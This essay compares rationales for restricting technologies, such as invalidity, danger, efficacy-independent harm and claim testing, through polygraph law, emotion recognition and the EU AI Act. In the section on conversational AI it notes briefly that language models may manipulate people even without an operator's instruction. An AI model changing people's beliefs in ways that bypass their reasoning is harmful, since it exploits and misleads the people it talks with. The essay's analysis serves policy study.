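# Regulating AI capabilities on grounds that they do not work as claimed

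## Background: two different reasons to restrict a technology

Governments restrict some technologies because they fail to do what their sellers claim, and others because of the harm they would do if they worked. Both reasons can support the same ban, so people can vote for it together even if they disagree about whether the technology works. In the United States in the 1980s, a Senate committee raised one of these objections to the lie detector, and a state's highest court raised the other.

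The senators objected to the polygraph's errors. In the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), a report on a bill to limit testing by private employers, they reported more than two million polygraph tests a year, most of them to screen workers and job applicants. The American Medical Association had told them that the polygraph detects deception or honesty only somewhat better than chance. Another witness calculated that examiners wrongly labelled at least 400,000 honest workers a year as deceptive, and that this hurt them at work. The committee wanted to prohibit all routine screening because it saw little or no evidence that such tests were valid. It would permit tests about a specific incident, such as a theft, under safeguards, because it found some evidence that those were valid. A ban became law that June with the U.S. Congress' *Employee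 Polygraph Protection Act Of 1988* (1988).

Privacy was central to *Long Beach City Employees Assn. v. City of Long Beach* (1986), which the Supreme Court of California had decided two years earlier. The city's Marine Bureau suspected theft from its boat-launch machines, put in $700 of marked money, found $218 missing, and ordered 26 employees to take a polygraph test. Most complied after being told they could be dismissed if they refused. "If there is a quintessential zone of human privacy it is the mind," the court wrote, and a polygraph is meant to get past that privacy by recording a bodily reaction to a question even when the person stays silent. Formally, the court based its ruling on unequal treatment. California law already protected private workers and "public safety officers" from compulsory tests, and because the tests intruded on a fundamental right, the judges required a compelling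 reason for leaving other public employees unprotected. They found none, and did not decide whether privacy alone would have been enough to settle the case.

A polygraph that never erred would resolve the senators' main complaint, since no honest worker would fail it, but the judges' objection would remain. Perfect accuracy might well make matters worse on that count, because the employer would then reliably learn what the employee had chosen to keep private.

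### Four approaches

The senators relied on the *invalidity rationale*, the argument for restricting a technology because it does not do what its sellers claim. The harm comes from people acting on the technology's mistakes, as when an employer rejects an honest applicant based on a chart.

The *danger rationale* is the argument for restricting a technology because of the harm it would do if it worked. In a footnote, the California judges discussed a technology that would be objectionable only because it was accurate. A law review had speculated that scientists might one day build a machine to read thoughts from impulses in the brain, and the judges wrote that such a machine would implicate "the same core privacy interests" as the polygraph.

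Much of what happened in Long Beach, though, would have been just as objectionable with a fake machine. Before attaching any instruments, the examiner asked one employee about arrests, psychiatric treatment and marijuana, and people who refused to go along had reason to fear for their jobs. These complaints fall under the *efficacy-independent rationale*, the argument that a use is wrong whether or not the technology works, for example because it is coercive or because someone intends it to deceive. California's legislature had used such an argument in 1963, when it barred private employers from compelling tests. It said that the tests were not entirely accurate, and also that they created suspense and distrust between employers and employees, which a flawless test could do just as easily. Some of the polygraph's defenders are likewise indifferent to its accuracy. The Senate committee quoted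 a noted examiner who called it "the best confession-getter since the cattle-prod".

*Claim testing* means allowing a technology but requiring its seller to prove their claims about it, before or after sale. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, has power over deceptive trade practices. Sedenberg and Chuang (2017) argue in *Smile for the Camera* that it could use this power against a company whose advertising misleads buyers about what its emotion-reading product can do. The product could stay on the market if the company corrected the claim. They note that this remedy applies to private sellers of consumer products and services, but not to a government that builds or uses such a system itself.

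### The three technologies

A polygraph records a person's body during questioning, using a cuff on the upper arm to track blood pressure, two tubes around the chest to track breathing, and electrodes on two fingers to track sweat through its effect on the skin's conductivity. Examiners compare the reactions to different questions to judge whether the person is lying. In the version common in job screening, a stronger reaction to questions about the matter at hand than to neutral ones counts as deception. The version more usual in criminal investigations instead uses "control" questions that should trouble almost everybody, such as "Did you ever steal anything?" An honest person should react more to the control question, and a guilty person more to the question about the crime. The instruments measure the body well enough, but the inference from a bodily reaction to a lie is disputed, since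 fear, anger or embarrassment can produce the same reaction. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found the evidence for the test's accuracy "scanty and scientifically weak".

Emotion recognition is software that infers a person's feelings from the face, voice, body or physiological signals. *Emotional privacy* (Prégent, 2026) traces the early systems to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that a few basic emotions each produce a distinct facial expression that is the same in every population. These systems locate key points on the face, measure how far they have moved from neutral, and match the result to a label such as anger or joy. Later systems learn the match from large collections of labelled images instead of following written rules, and the newest combine the face with voice, gesture, heartbeat or brain activity and work on live video. Sellers'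 claims have grown too. In 2025, Neurologyca announced that its Kopernica platform interprets a broad range of emotional and cognitive states "with scientific precision" and in real time. Critics accept that a smile or a scowl is easy to detect, but they doubt the inference from outward sign to inner state, as they do with the polygraph, because what an expression reveals about a person's feelings depends heavily on context.

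Conversational AI programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, answer people in ordinary language. Each is built on a large language model, which developers train on a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues, and then train further to give useful replies. The model is suited to persuasion because it bases each response on the conversation so far. It can answer the objection a person has just raised, drop an argument that failed and try another, and do this with many people at once. An operator may instruct it to promote a product or a candidate, but it may also sway people without any such instruction. The concern is harmful manipulation, which means changing people's beliefs or behaviour in ways that bypass or exploit their reasoning and harm them. Companies sell these programs mainly as assistants, so the strongest claims about their power to influence people may come from someone other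 than the seller.

A polygraph test or an emotion recognition system works if its findings about a person are correct, whereas a persuasive program works if it changes what listeners believe or do, even if it does so with falsehoods. One product can do both jobs. Prégent recounts that at an OpenAI event in May 2024, ChatGPT read a bedtime story in different emotional tones and a few minutes later described a researcher's mood from his face. Seven years earlier, Sedenberg and Chuang had warned that readings of emotion could help someone target political propaganda.

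### What each approach predicts

A rule that is really based on either reason should change with how well the technology performs, but how it should change depends on the reason.

| Approach | If the technology fails | If it works partly | If it works well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidity rationale | Restrict it | Restrict the uses in which it fails; allow the rest with safeguards | Lift the restriction |
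| Danger rationale | No ground for a restriction yet, except a forecast that it will soon work | Restrict it in proportion to what it can do | Restrict it most tightly |
| Efficacy-independent rationale | Restrict the wrongful use | Restrict the wrongful use | Restrict the wrongful use |
| Claim testing | The seller may not make the claim, or may not sell at all where proof must come first | The seller may claim only what the evidence supports | The seller may sell it with the full claim |

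These entries are predictions that actual rules can contradict. They can be usefully tested in cases where a technology improved or lawmakers came to believe it had, since lawmakers act on their beliefs about a device rather than its true error rate. In such cases, a lawmaker concerned only about invalidity should relax the rule, while one concerned about danger should tighten it or pass one for the first time. The Senate committee's bill already fits the middle of the top row, with its ban on screening tests and its safeguards for tests about specific incidents.

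The entry for danger and a failing technology is the least secure. Someone who expects a device to work within a few years may want the rule in place before then, while fewer people have invested money in the device or formed habits around it. Prégent openly argues this way in a thesis on "fully functional" emotion recognition, which Prégent says does not yet exist. An anticipatory rule will look like a ban on something harmless when it passes, and whether it was wise depends on the forecast that the device will work.

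Mixed reasons make the predictions even less clear. In *State Emp. Union v. Dept. of Mental Health* (1987), the Supreme Court of Texas struck down a state agency's mandatory polygraph policy as a violation of privacy, but it also noted the trial court's finding that the test was too unreliable to be a reasonable way to identify guilty employees. A more accurate polygraph would have resolved the reliability problem but not the privacy violation. The California court went further and treated error as part of the intrusion. Because the polygraph records general emotional arousal, it can detect guilt about events that the person only imagined, and an employer may then hold a fantasy against someone as if it had really happened. If a rule with mixed reasons like these survives an improvement in accuracy, that does not by itself show which reason kept it in place.

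### The words of a rule and the reason for it

A rule can also remain unchanged because legislatures enact its wording and not the reasons behind it. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the 1988 Act cover the polygraph, the voice stress analyser and "any other similar device" used to form "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty of an individual". The definition depends on what people use the device for, not on how accurate it is, so the Act would cover even a lie detector that was always right. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) still list the same devices.

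The Senate committee deliberately made its definition broad enough to cover devices that companies might later market as "purported" lie detectors. Its exemption for specific incidents applied only to the polygraph, the one device for which it had found some evidence. Under that bill, a new machine far better than the polygraph would therefore have faced stricter rules because of a judgement about the evidence as it stood in 1988. Congress could instead have forbidden employers to use any lie detector *without proof of its accuracy*. That clause would have written the reason for the restriction into the rule and exempted any device proven accurate, making the ban a form of claim testing.

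A law's wording can also cover less than its rationale implies. The committee's bill exempted government employers because the committee held that the Constitution already protected their staff. It also exempted certain defence and intelligence contractors, for national security reasons and because their tests were closely regulated and never the sole basis for a decision. Senator Dan Quayle, who voted against the bill, called this a double standard. If the polygraph is too unreliable for a drug wholesaler, he asked, why is it reliable for certain defence contractors? Quayle did not trust the polygraph either, but he opposed the bill because he thought hiring decisions were none of the federal government's business. He accepted the premise of the invalidity rationale, that the test does not work, but did not think it justified federal regulation.

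Lawmakers may also have reasons other than the one they put first. In a later passage on the bill's effects, the same committee listed an end to "the invasion of privacy inherent in the preemployment and random tests" among the benefits. If lie detectors became accurate, a defender of the Act could still cite that benefit, though the committee's main argument was that the tests make errors. Prégent sees a similar problem ahead for emotion recognition under the EU's AI Act, whose stated reasons mainly concern technical unreliability and the handling of data. Prégent argues that a fully functional system would do further harm, above all to privacy, and that regulators should weigh this harm before such systems arrive.

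## The case for restricting technology that does not work

Prégent wants regulators to prepare for emotion recognition that works. Other critics think that debate about AI already assumes too readily that the technology works. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that regulators should settle whether a product works before they ask whether it is fair or ethical. A product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, so the decision is "a much simpler calculation" than it is for a working product, and the product should not be on the market.

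Much work on fairness does not test whether the technology works. Auditors of AI hiring tools mostly check whether a tool meets the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. They rarely check whether the tool picks people who are better at the job, so a tool that chose applicants at random would usually pass. Researchers who look for the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness likewise assume that the tool has some accuracy.

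### How AI products fail

Raji and colleagues started from a database of more than 800 AI controversies, built with the help of journalists. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology, and sorted the failures into four classes. Because the collection contains only failures, it shows how AI fails but not how often.

Some products attempt an impossible task. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on inferring "criminality" from a person's appearance "with no racial bias". Critics replied in an open letter that the only plausible link between appearance and "criminality" is the bias already built into the category.

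Engineering failures come from mistakes in design or construction. In 2011 Idaho set out to build a formula to limit publicly funded Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Some recipients' allowances fell drastically, and the formula stayed a trade secret until a court ordered its disclosure. The builders had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors and nonsensical entries and based the formula on the rest.

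Other products fail after release, in conditions their makers did not plan for. In one year, Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches, which greatly raised the chance of a false match.

Communication failures occur when sellers misdescribe their products. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's facial recognition service on members of the US Congress at its default setting, and the service wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon answered that police should accept only matches with at least 95% confidence. But it had promoted the service using thresholds of 80% or 85%, and the advice to set a higher one was deep in manuals that customers did not read.

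Cleaner data would have helped in Idaho, and a filter for bad photographs or a prominent warning would have helped the police, but no similar fix exists for the criminality detector.

### From a false output to a person who cannot answer it

A wrong output does little harm until somebody acts on it. In 2014 BBC journalists revealed that some international students in Britain were paying others to sit their English exams. The testing organisation ETS then used voice recognition to look for stand-ins, and classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. Experts for the two sides later gave estimates of the voice recognition's error rate that ranged from 1% to 30%.

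The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, began cancelling visas even though it could not validate these results itself and had not yet sought an expert opinion on them. Some 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, but only a fraction of the winners did so by disproving the accusation. Officials who hear appeals may also be unable to challenge a system's results. In Idaho, reviewers said it was "beyond my authority and my expertise to question the quality of this result".

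Someone whom software has labelled angry or dishonest has a harder time contesting the label than a student accused of cheating, who can at least argue about whether a specific event happened. Marda and Jakubowska, writing for the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), argue that people have no way to disprove such a label, so whoever runs the system decides what counts as the truth. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, conclude that the institution should carry the burden of proof. In their hypothetical example, an employer has a model that accurately predicts how long people stay in a job, but reads a low forecast as a lack of diligence and rejects the applicant. The forecast may be sound, but it is not evidence about diligence, and the applicant should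 not have to prove a hidden trait to get the decision reviewed.

Belief that a system works can be enough to cause harm. In its *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the digital rights group Access Now considered police who seize someone at a protest because software flagged the person as potentially aggressive. It argued that "the consequences are real" whether or not the inference was flawed. People will also change their behavior if they think a system is watching them. Access Now's example is Canon, which installed office cameras that let only smiling workers into certain rooms. However, this example fits the invalidity rationale poorly, because the cameras may have detected smiles accurately and the workers would still have had to smile.

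### Tasks that no system could perform

In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) uses the term "Impossible AI" for systems sold to do tasks that no AI could ever perform, such as inferring criminality, sexuality or emotion. The reason for calling the task impossible differs in each case.

On this view, criminality is not a human trait, so a detector has nothing to detect. Sexuality is a real part of a person's identity, but Sharma argues that nobody can map a "subjective social construct" onto physical features. Emotions are also real and sometimes show, but the scientific objection to detecting them is that people do not express an emotion in one fixed way and that expressions vary across cultures.

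If criminality is not a trait, no experiment could show that the detector works. The claim about sexuality is less secure, because the business school professor Michal Kosinski has reported that neural networks can detect sexual and political orientation from photographs of faces. Access Now calls this research flawed, and adds that reading politics from a face treats opinions as fixed by biology: "I can change my political views, but I cannot change my face." However, a prediction can be more accurate than chance even if biology fixes neither orientation, because a photograph also shows age, grooming and dress. It would still be impossible to read either orientation from the face itself.

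Mukundan and colleagues offer a more general argument, which explains why extra data may not help. Let *o* stand for everything an institution records about people, including any outcomes and labels, and *z* for the hidden trait. Any complete account of the two has the form

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Here p(o) is how often each recording occurs, and q(z | o) is the probability of trait value *z* given that recording. Summing their product over all values of *z* gives p(o) for any q, so different versions of q fit the recordings equally well.

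Suppose that 100 applicants frown during video interviews. Perhaps 90 of them are hostile and 10 are concentrating, or perhaps the reverse. The recordings would show the same 100 frowns in either case, and recording a million more would not show which is true. If onlookers label the frowns "hostile", those labels also only record how the applicants appear, so a system trained on them learns to predict what onlookers would say.

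Deciding between the accounts requires a different kind of evidence, or a well-supported assumption that connects the recording to the trait. Doctors can make that connection for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease with a clinical definition and visible signs in the retina, and software has detected it accurately from photographs. The argument therefore shows only that a given body of evidence cannot establish a trait by itself, not that the trait can never be established. Emotion seems the hardest of Sharma's examples to call impossible to infer, because people can report what they feel. Researchers can check inferences from the face against these reports, although the reports are imperfect.

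Sharma admits that impossibility is hard to prove. Arguments for it often rest on philosophical or contested claims, and many researchers, companies and members of the public see the trouble with emotion detection as "a hurdle, not a wall". Sharma does not defend a particular list of impossible systems or a ban on all of them.

### The campaign against emotion recognition

European campaigners were less cautious. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act mostly required companies to tell people when an emotion recognition system was operating, with stricter duties for police and border authorities. Access Now objected that the main harm does not come from people being unaware of the system, and it saw a strong case for prohibiting every use.

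Marda and Jakubowska made the same demand while legislators were still debating the Act. They pointed to a programme that the US Department of Homeland Security introduced in 2007, which trained airport officers to spot deception, stress and fear in travellers' expressions and movements. Some of the officers thought it lacked scientific validity, and government auditors called for cuts to its funding. The EU had nevertheless paid for iBorderCtrl, an experiment that used facial expressions to judge whether people were lying about their immigration claims. Marda and Jakubowska argued that more training would not make such software accurate, because these systems "by definition, will never do what they claim to do".

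The final Act prohibited emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. In its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research group, asked for a ban in all contexts. It said the technology "doesn't work" and called the goal of reading emotions from outward signs "likely impossible".

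The campaigners have better evidence that these products fail than that they must always fail. Marda and Jakubowska cite a 2019 review of over a thousand papers as finding no reliable relationship between expressions and inner states. EPIC reports the correlation as having "limited reliability", which is a good reason not to discipline a student over it but does not show that the products can never work. EPIC's most vivid example is an "aggression detector" sold to American schools. ProPublica, a news organisation, examined it in 2019 and found that cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off. Its developers had trained it in a Dutch pub district, and training it in schools might have prevented some of these false alarms.

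Opponents of a general ban point to the benefits that would be lost. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, accepts that banning emotion recognition might help protect fundamental rights, but expects a ban to curtail useful innovation. Mukundan and colleagues respond that if a benefit depends on an inference about a person, it should count only as far as evidence supports the inference. A promise to comfort distressed patients would count for little until the seller had shown that the software can tell who is distressed. If a trial showed that patients did better with the software, that benefit would still count, though it would not prove that the software can detect distress.

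### Never, or not yet

In October 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warned organisations about emotion analysis technologies in *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people*. "They may not work yet, or indeed ever," said Stephen Bonner, the deputy commissioner. Computer Weekly's *ICO warns against using biometrics for emotional analysis* reported that this was the regulator's first blanket warning about a technology's ineffectiveness. The ICO threatened to investigate organisations that used these technologies irresponsibly.

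Bonner distinguishes technology that does not work "yet" from technology that cannot "ever" work, and the two call for different rules. If a technology does not work yet, regulators have reason to keep it out of hiring or policing for now and to let the seller return with better evidence. A permanent ban on this ground would stay in force after the reason for it had gone. If the technology can never work, no later product could justify lifting the ban, so lawmakers need not schedule a review. The invalidity rationale therefore supports a permanent rule only where the task is impossible, which is also the hardest case to prove.

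A judgement that a technology cannot work can become outdated. Raji and colleagues describe many predictive policing tools, which forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them, as practically impossible because accurate data on when and where crimes occur "does not and will never exist". But they also say that practical impossibility can result from policy or social choices, and that a task may be impossible for one developer and possible for another. A ban based on missing data needs to be reviewed if someone finds a way to collect the data. A judgement that a technology is immature can become outdated much faster. In the same paper, Raji and colleagues complained that people worried about the misuse of large language models tended to dismiss the models' practical limitations. They were judging the models of 2022, and today's are far more capable.

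In practice, the ICO has acted as if the answer were "not yet". Bonner said that the only sustainable systems would be "fully functional, accountable and backed by science", which gives developers a standard to aim for. The ICO told Tech Monitor that it would not ban using AI to identify people who seem upset, and that a company might even offer them extra support. It said that inferring from their biometrics that they were attempting fraud would go too far.

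The ICO's later statements repeat its doubts but do not call for prohibition. In *Where we will focus*, part of a 2025 strategy, the regulator called tools that infer emotions, traits or intentions "speculative AI systems" and the science behind them "highly contested". It planned to set a high threshold for using them lawfully, according to Inside Privacy's *The ICO's AI and biometrics strategy*. In the *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO asked for specific law on when police may use inferential technology and whether they need extra safeguards. Privacy International's *Submission to the UK Home Office Consultation on a Legal framework* (2026) included the same technology in a list of police uses to prohibit.

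The ICO's 2026 response also shows how easily objections to a technology's failure mix with objections to its success. The ICO warned that emotional AI may reveal "highly sensitive information" through "highly contested forms of analysis". The second phrase questions whether the analysis works, but software can reveal a person's feelings only when it identifies them correctly.

### What the argument offers regulators

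People who disagree about privacy, policing or how much power employers should have can still agree that nobody should lose a job because of a faulty machine. Raji and colleagues add that performance failures are often easier to measure than other harms, and so harder to dismiss.

Existing law also covers many of these failures. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find," they write of the United States. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can recall products that injure people. Warranty law requires goods to be fit for their ordinary purpose. Discrimination law requires a hiring tool to predict what it is supposed to predict, before a court considers whether the tool is too discriminatory. Due process forbids arbitrary government decisions, and a tool that does not work gives officials no sound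 basis for a decision.

Some of these routes are limited. A warranty claim mostly gets the buyer's money back, which does not help an applicant the buyer rejected. As of 2022, no American court had reached a product liability verdict over defective software. Authorities may also fail to use the powers they have. Sharma found that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had issued guidance on AI hiring tools that dealt entirely with bias and did not address whether the tools predict anything.

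It is also hardest to avoid arguments about values where a permanent ban is most tempting. An investigator can convince almost anyone that the data in Idaho were corrupt, but that justifies restricting the formula only until someone repairs it. Raji and colleagues concede that arguments for impossibility sometimes rest on "philosophical, controversial, or morally contested grounds" and are difficult to use in practice. Access Now's case against inferring politics from faces, for example, depends on a view of human dignity as well as on evidence.

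### When the product starts to work

Like the senators' complaint about the polygraph, this argument no longer supports restricting a product once the product works. Raji and colleagues largely accept this. They present functionality as "a necessary first step" and a minimum requirement for sale, after which people can weigh costs and benefits in the usual way. If a task is impossible, no product will ever perform it, so the argument will continue to apply.

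Campaigners reply that they also have other objections. "Even if we were to discard this foundational issue," Marda and Jakubowska write, emotion recognition would still violate human dignity, because it sorts people by the most intimate parts of their lives and requires constant surveillance. EPIC likewise holds that harms to privacy and autonomy "exist regardless of the efficacy of the product". This reply may well justify keeping a ban, but it relies on the danger and efficacy-independent rationales instead. It also gives up a practical advantage of the original argument, which let legislators vote for the ban because the software did not work, without having to agree that reading emotions violates dignity. They may not agree with that claim once the software improves.

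Mukundan and colleagues incorporate the second objection from the start. They require an institution to justify the step from data to a claim about a person, and then separately the step from that claim to a decision. Strong evidence for the claim cannot override independent legal limits on what the institution may do with it. An employer who could perfectly predict which applicants would leave within a year would still have to show that this was a relevant and permissible reason to reject them.

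## The case for restricting technology that would be dangerous if it worked

If an employer's predictions are perfect, any limit on using them needs a reason other than error. The philosopher Alexandra Prégent offers one for emotion recognition in *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies* (2026). She imagines an "ideal" system that combines face, voice, behaviour and bodily signals, adjusts for differences between individuals and cultures, and reliably infers what people feel in real time. Prégent argues that the system's accuracy would damage ordinary dealings between people, whereas companies that sell emotion recognition argue that it would make people more open and honest with each other.

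Prégent's argument requires only that emotions show in people's bodies and behaviour regularly enough for a machine to sort them into rough categories, such as anger and sadness. She does not assume that each emotion has its own fixed facial expression, a claim that critics of the technology reject.

### Why people need to be partly unreadable

Developers of emotion recognition prefer to study spontaneous expressions, such as the smile a happy person may give without meaning to, because these track feelings more closely. Prégent argues that intentional expressions matter more in social life. A mother may smile to encourage her toddler to take a few more steps, and a teacher hides frustration so that a struggling student will keep trying. A worried doctor speaks calmly to comfort a patient, and colleagues smile despite minor irritations and keep working together.

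These expressions work only if other people can partly read them. A face has to reveal something for a warm look to comfort anyone, but the teacher could not spare the student if it revealed everything. People treat an expression as evidence, weigh it against what they know of the person and the situation, and stay ready to change their minds. Prégent calls this need for interpretation "epistemic friction".

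Her main example is an apology. Suppose a man has wronged a friend and wants to make amends, but is still irritated about their quarrel. He lowers his gaze and softens his voice. The friend sees contrition and accepts the apology. Both now expect him to behave better, so he has committed himself to an attitude he does not yet feel.

Now suppose the friend is wearing glasses that display other people's emotions, and they correctly show "irritation". The friend decides that the man's soft voice was an act and rejects an apology that he meant. The glasses have also changed what the friend counts as sincerity. Ordinarily an apology is sincere if the person stands by it and acts on it afterwards, but the friend now expects the right feeling at the moment it is made. Prégent fears that institutions would adopt the same standard and judge a nurse by how anxious she felt instead of how well she reassured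 her patients.

If the glasses were unreliable, the man could at least answer that they are often wrong. He could not say this of reliable glasses, which is one way greater accuracy can be a reason for restraint. But the friend's trust in the glasses is what ruins the apology, and a false reading would do the same damage if the friend believed it. Accuracy makes the harm worse because it earns trust and makes that trust reasonable, but part of Prégent's argument also applies to unreliable systems that people believe.

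People might adapt to such glasses, as they have adapted to other technologies that exposed them. The man could say, "I'm still annoyed, but I was wrong and I'm sorry." Prégent replies that the new custom would not serve the same purpose as the old one, because people would lose the ability to take responsibility for an attitude before their feelings agree with it. Her reply is more convincing for polite smiles than for apologies. Friends sometimes admit to irritation while apologising, and the apology still works. But a polite smile is meant to keep irritation out of the conversation, so it would fail if the glasses captioned it "irritated".

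### Perceptive friends, volunteers and patients

One objection is that a perceptive friend might have noticed the irritation without any glasses, and nobody proposes to restrict that. In her thesis, Prégent takes this objection from the philosopher Jesper Ryberg, who raised it about street cameras and later about devices that read the brain. Ryberg asks what is wrong with a camera watching the street if a neighbour may do the same from a window.

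Prégent answers that small improvements can add up to a different practice, as they did when mobile phones became pocket computers on which calls are a minor feature. A person reads someone else's emotions during an encounter, with limited senses, and can be persuaded to correct a mistake. A fully functional system would read everyone continuously, using signals that no onlooker can perceive, such as heartbeat, and the people it read would have no say in the result.

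She concedes that it is almost impossible to pinpoint when a technology crosses this line, and she assumes that fully functional systems have crossed it "by definition". That assumption is enough for her imagined device, but a regulator judging real ones would have to look at features it can check, such as whether a system runs all the time, whether it uses signals that people cannot perceive, and whether an institution treats its output as final. A device that someone consults once and can argue with is much closer to the perceptive friend, however accurate it is.

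The argument also applies unevenly to people who choose to use the technology. In one of Prégent's scenarios, Alfred chooses to wear sensors to manage his stress. At a dinner with friends, his phone displays "arousal spike (87%)" while a friend's spouse is speaking, and two guests see it. The harm comes from the public alert. Prégent suggests feedback that Alfred can look up in private, which would leave him free to monitor himself.

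Prégent doubts that consent protects employees whose emotions are monitored, because their employer has so much power over them. Marie, for example, a surgeon in the middle of a custody dispute, arrives at a hospital where a monitor rates her "Not emotionally ready to proceed" and locks her out of signing orders. Prégent would instead restrict what employers may do with the readings, and keep them out of performance reviews, disciplinary procedures and judgements of sincerity.

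Medical uses are mostly outside the argument. According to Leiden University's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?*, Prégent accepts that the technology could help doctors detect neurological disorders early. A patient having such a test is not using his face to apologise to the doctor or to reassure her, so the reading displaces nothing. Prégent also accepts that the technology could help people who struggle to recognise emotions. This case is harder because the device reads other people, such as someone apologising to the wearer, who have not volunteered to be read.

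Prégent can allow for such cases because other interests may outweigh the moral right she defends. She mentions lie detection and border control as places where emotional transparency might prevent harm, and she accepts closer scrutiny in narrow, high-stakes settings that already have their own rules and accountability. She objects to extending that scrutiny to everyday life. A device that exposed a manipulator's feigned kindness would also expose the feelings a tired parent hides in order to be kind.

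### Acting before the capability arrives

Similar reasoning applies to any technology whose harm depends on its success. The expected harm from its success is *p × H*, where *p* is the probability that the technology will work by a certain date and *H* is the harm it would then do. If a regulator puts *p* at 10% today and 60% in three years, the expected harm grows sixfold over that time, even if nobody has yet been hurt. *H* can grow too, as when a device that could read one face at a time becomes able to read a crowd.

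Legislation can take years, so a lawmaker who waits for proof of harm may act too late. Prégent bases her preference for early rules on the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. The dilemma is that society can easily shape a technology before it knows what the technology will do, but by the time it knows, change is difficult. Prégent notes that if anyone could check a politician's remorse with a phone app, it might be impossible in practice to stop them, whatever an ethical assessment concluded.

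Lawmakers can prepare a restriction now that takes effect only when a system reaches a measured level of ability, as some AI developers do with the capability thresholds in their own policies. If no system reaches that level, the rule imposes little burden. It does require somebody to measure the ability honestly, and before the product has spread.

A rise in expected harm is not enough to justify a tighter rule, because a working product, unlike a broken one, has benefits that usually rise too. Patients want a sharper medical scan because it reveals more about them. Anyone who argues for restriction because of danger must therefore show that the harm outgrows the benefit, falls on people who do not share in the benefit, or cannot be reversed. Prégent answers that society as a whole depends on expressions being partly opaque. On this view, anyone who defends emotion recognition in the name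 of safety or efficiency must treat privacy as a competing public interest, not merely an individual concern.

Forecasts can also be wrong. Prégent acknowledges that philosophers who write about future technology may drift into scenarios with no practical significance, which is known in Québec as "shovelling clouds". To avoid this, she based her scenario on current research, products and regulation. Her moral conclusions depend only on the assumption that the systems work, so they would still hold if she were wrong about the engineering. For the same reason, a regulator cannot use them to estimate *p*.

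### Can a technology be both useless and invasive?

In 2023, when the European Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education, Daniel Castro, in *Is Mona Lisa Happy?*, accused the technology's critics of contradicting themselves. Sometimes they call it shockingly invasive, he wrote, and sometimes they call it snake oil. His argument has three premises:

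1. If the technology cannot detect emotions, it does not violate people's privacy.
2. Critics say that it cannot detect emotions.
3. Critics say that it violates people's privacy.

If the first premise is true, the critics cannot be right on both counts. A German court accepted something close to that premise when it held that the human dignity objection to the polygraph did not apply because the test was invalid.

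The premise is doubtful, however. If the hospital's monitor is wrong about Marie and she is calm, she may still have to explain her divorce to her employer to get back to work. A false reading can therefore force her to disclose something as private as a true one would.

Critics can also accept the premise and avoid the contradiction by making their claims conditional. They can argue that the software harms people through its mistakes if it fails, and by exposing what they feel if it works. Marda and Jakubowska argue roughly like this when they say that emotion recognition can never work and then object to it on the assumption that it does. Their position is consistent because they object to what would happen if it worked, without claiming that it does.

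The conditional argument is logically valid, but it proves only that there will be some harm. Nearly every technology does some harm, so a case for restriction needs more. Let *N*₀ be the harm minus the benefit if the technology fails, and *N*₁ the same difference if it works. The expected net harm is

(1 − *p*) × *N*₀ + *p* × *N*₁

If both differences are positive, the total is positive for every value of *p*, so a regulator can restrict the technology without first deciding whether it works. This is an advantage when experts disagree, but critics must show that harm exceeds benefit in each case for the same use of the technology. They cannot combine the errors of a hiring tool with the intrusiveness of a police camera to justify banning both. Critics who are certain that the technology can never work set *p* to zero, so their second objection, that it would be dangerous if it worked, has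 no weight in their own calculation, though they can still offer it to people who are less certain.

The argument must also cover systems that partly work. Castro holds that emotion recognition "frequently works but has many limitations". *N*₀ and *N*₁ describe only complete failure and complete success, so partial success needs a separate calculation. A system that read 100 employees and was right about 80 of them would expose the feelings of those 80 and misdescribe the feelings of the other 20, causing both harms at once.

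The harms may be milder than at either extreme. If everyone knows that one reading in five is wrong, any employee can plausibly deny a reading, and a sensible manager will ask before acting on it. That restores some of the friction that Prégent wants to protect. But the harms may also be worse. Managers would soon ignore a system that guessed at random, but they may trust one that is usually right and stop listening to the 20 employees it misread. The outcome depends on how people use the readings, so critics need evidence about actual workplaces as well as the two conditional claims.

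Mistakes can also differ between men and women. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) describes research in which emotion recognition systems and language models, given identical material, tended to assign sadness and joy to women and more aggressive or dominant states to men. A system could be right about most employees and still make a particular mistake far more often about one sex.

Partial success brings benefits too. The *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021) compares emotion recognition to machine translation and web search, which can be useful without understanding what the user really wants but sometimes produce inappropriate or harmful results. It concludes that machines will need some limited ability to recognise emotions if they are to deal with people usefully and respectfully, and that they will therefore cause some harm. Castro points to people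 who have difficulty identifying emotions, whom he puts at about 10% of the population, and to people who are blind or have low vision. An imperfect aid might serve them well, since they can ask the other person whether it is right.

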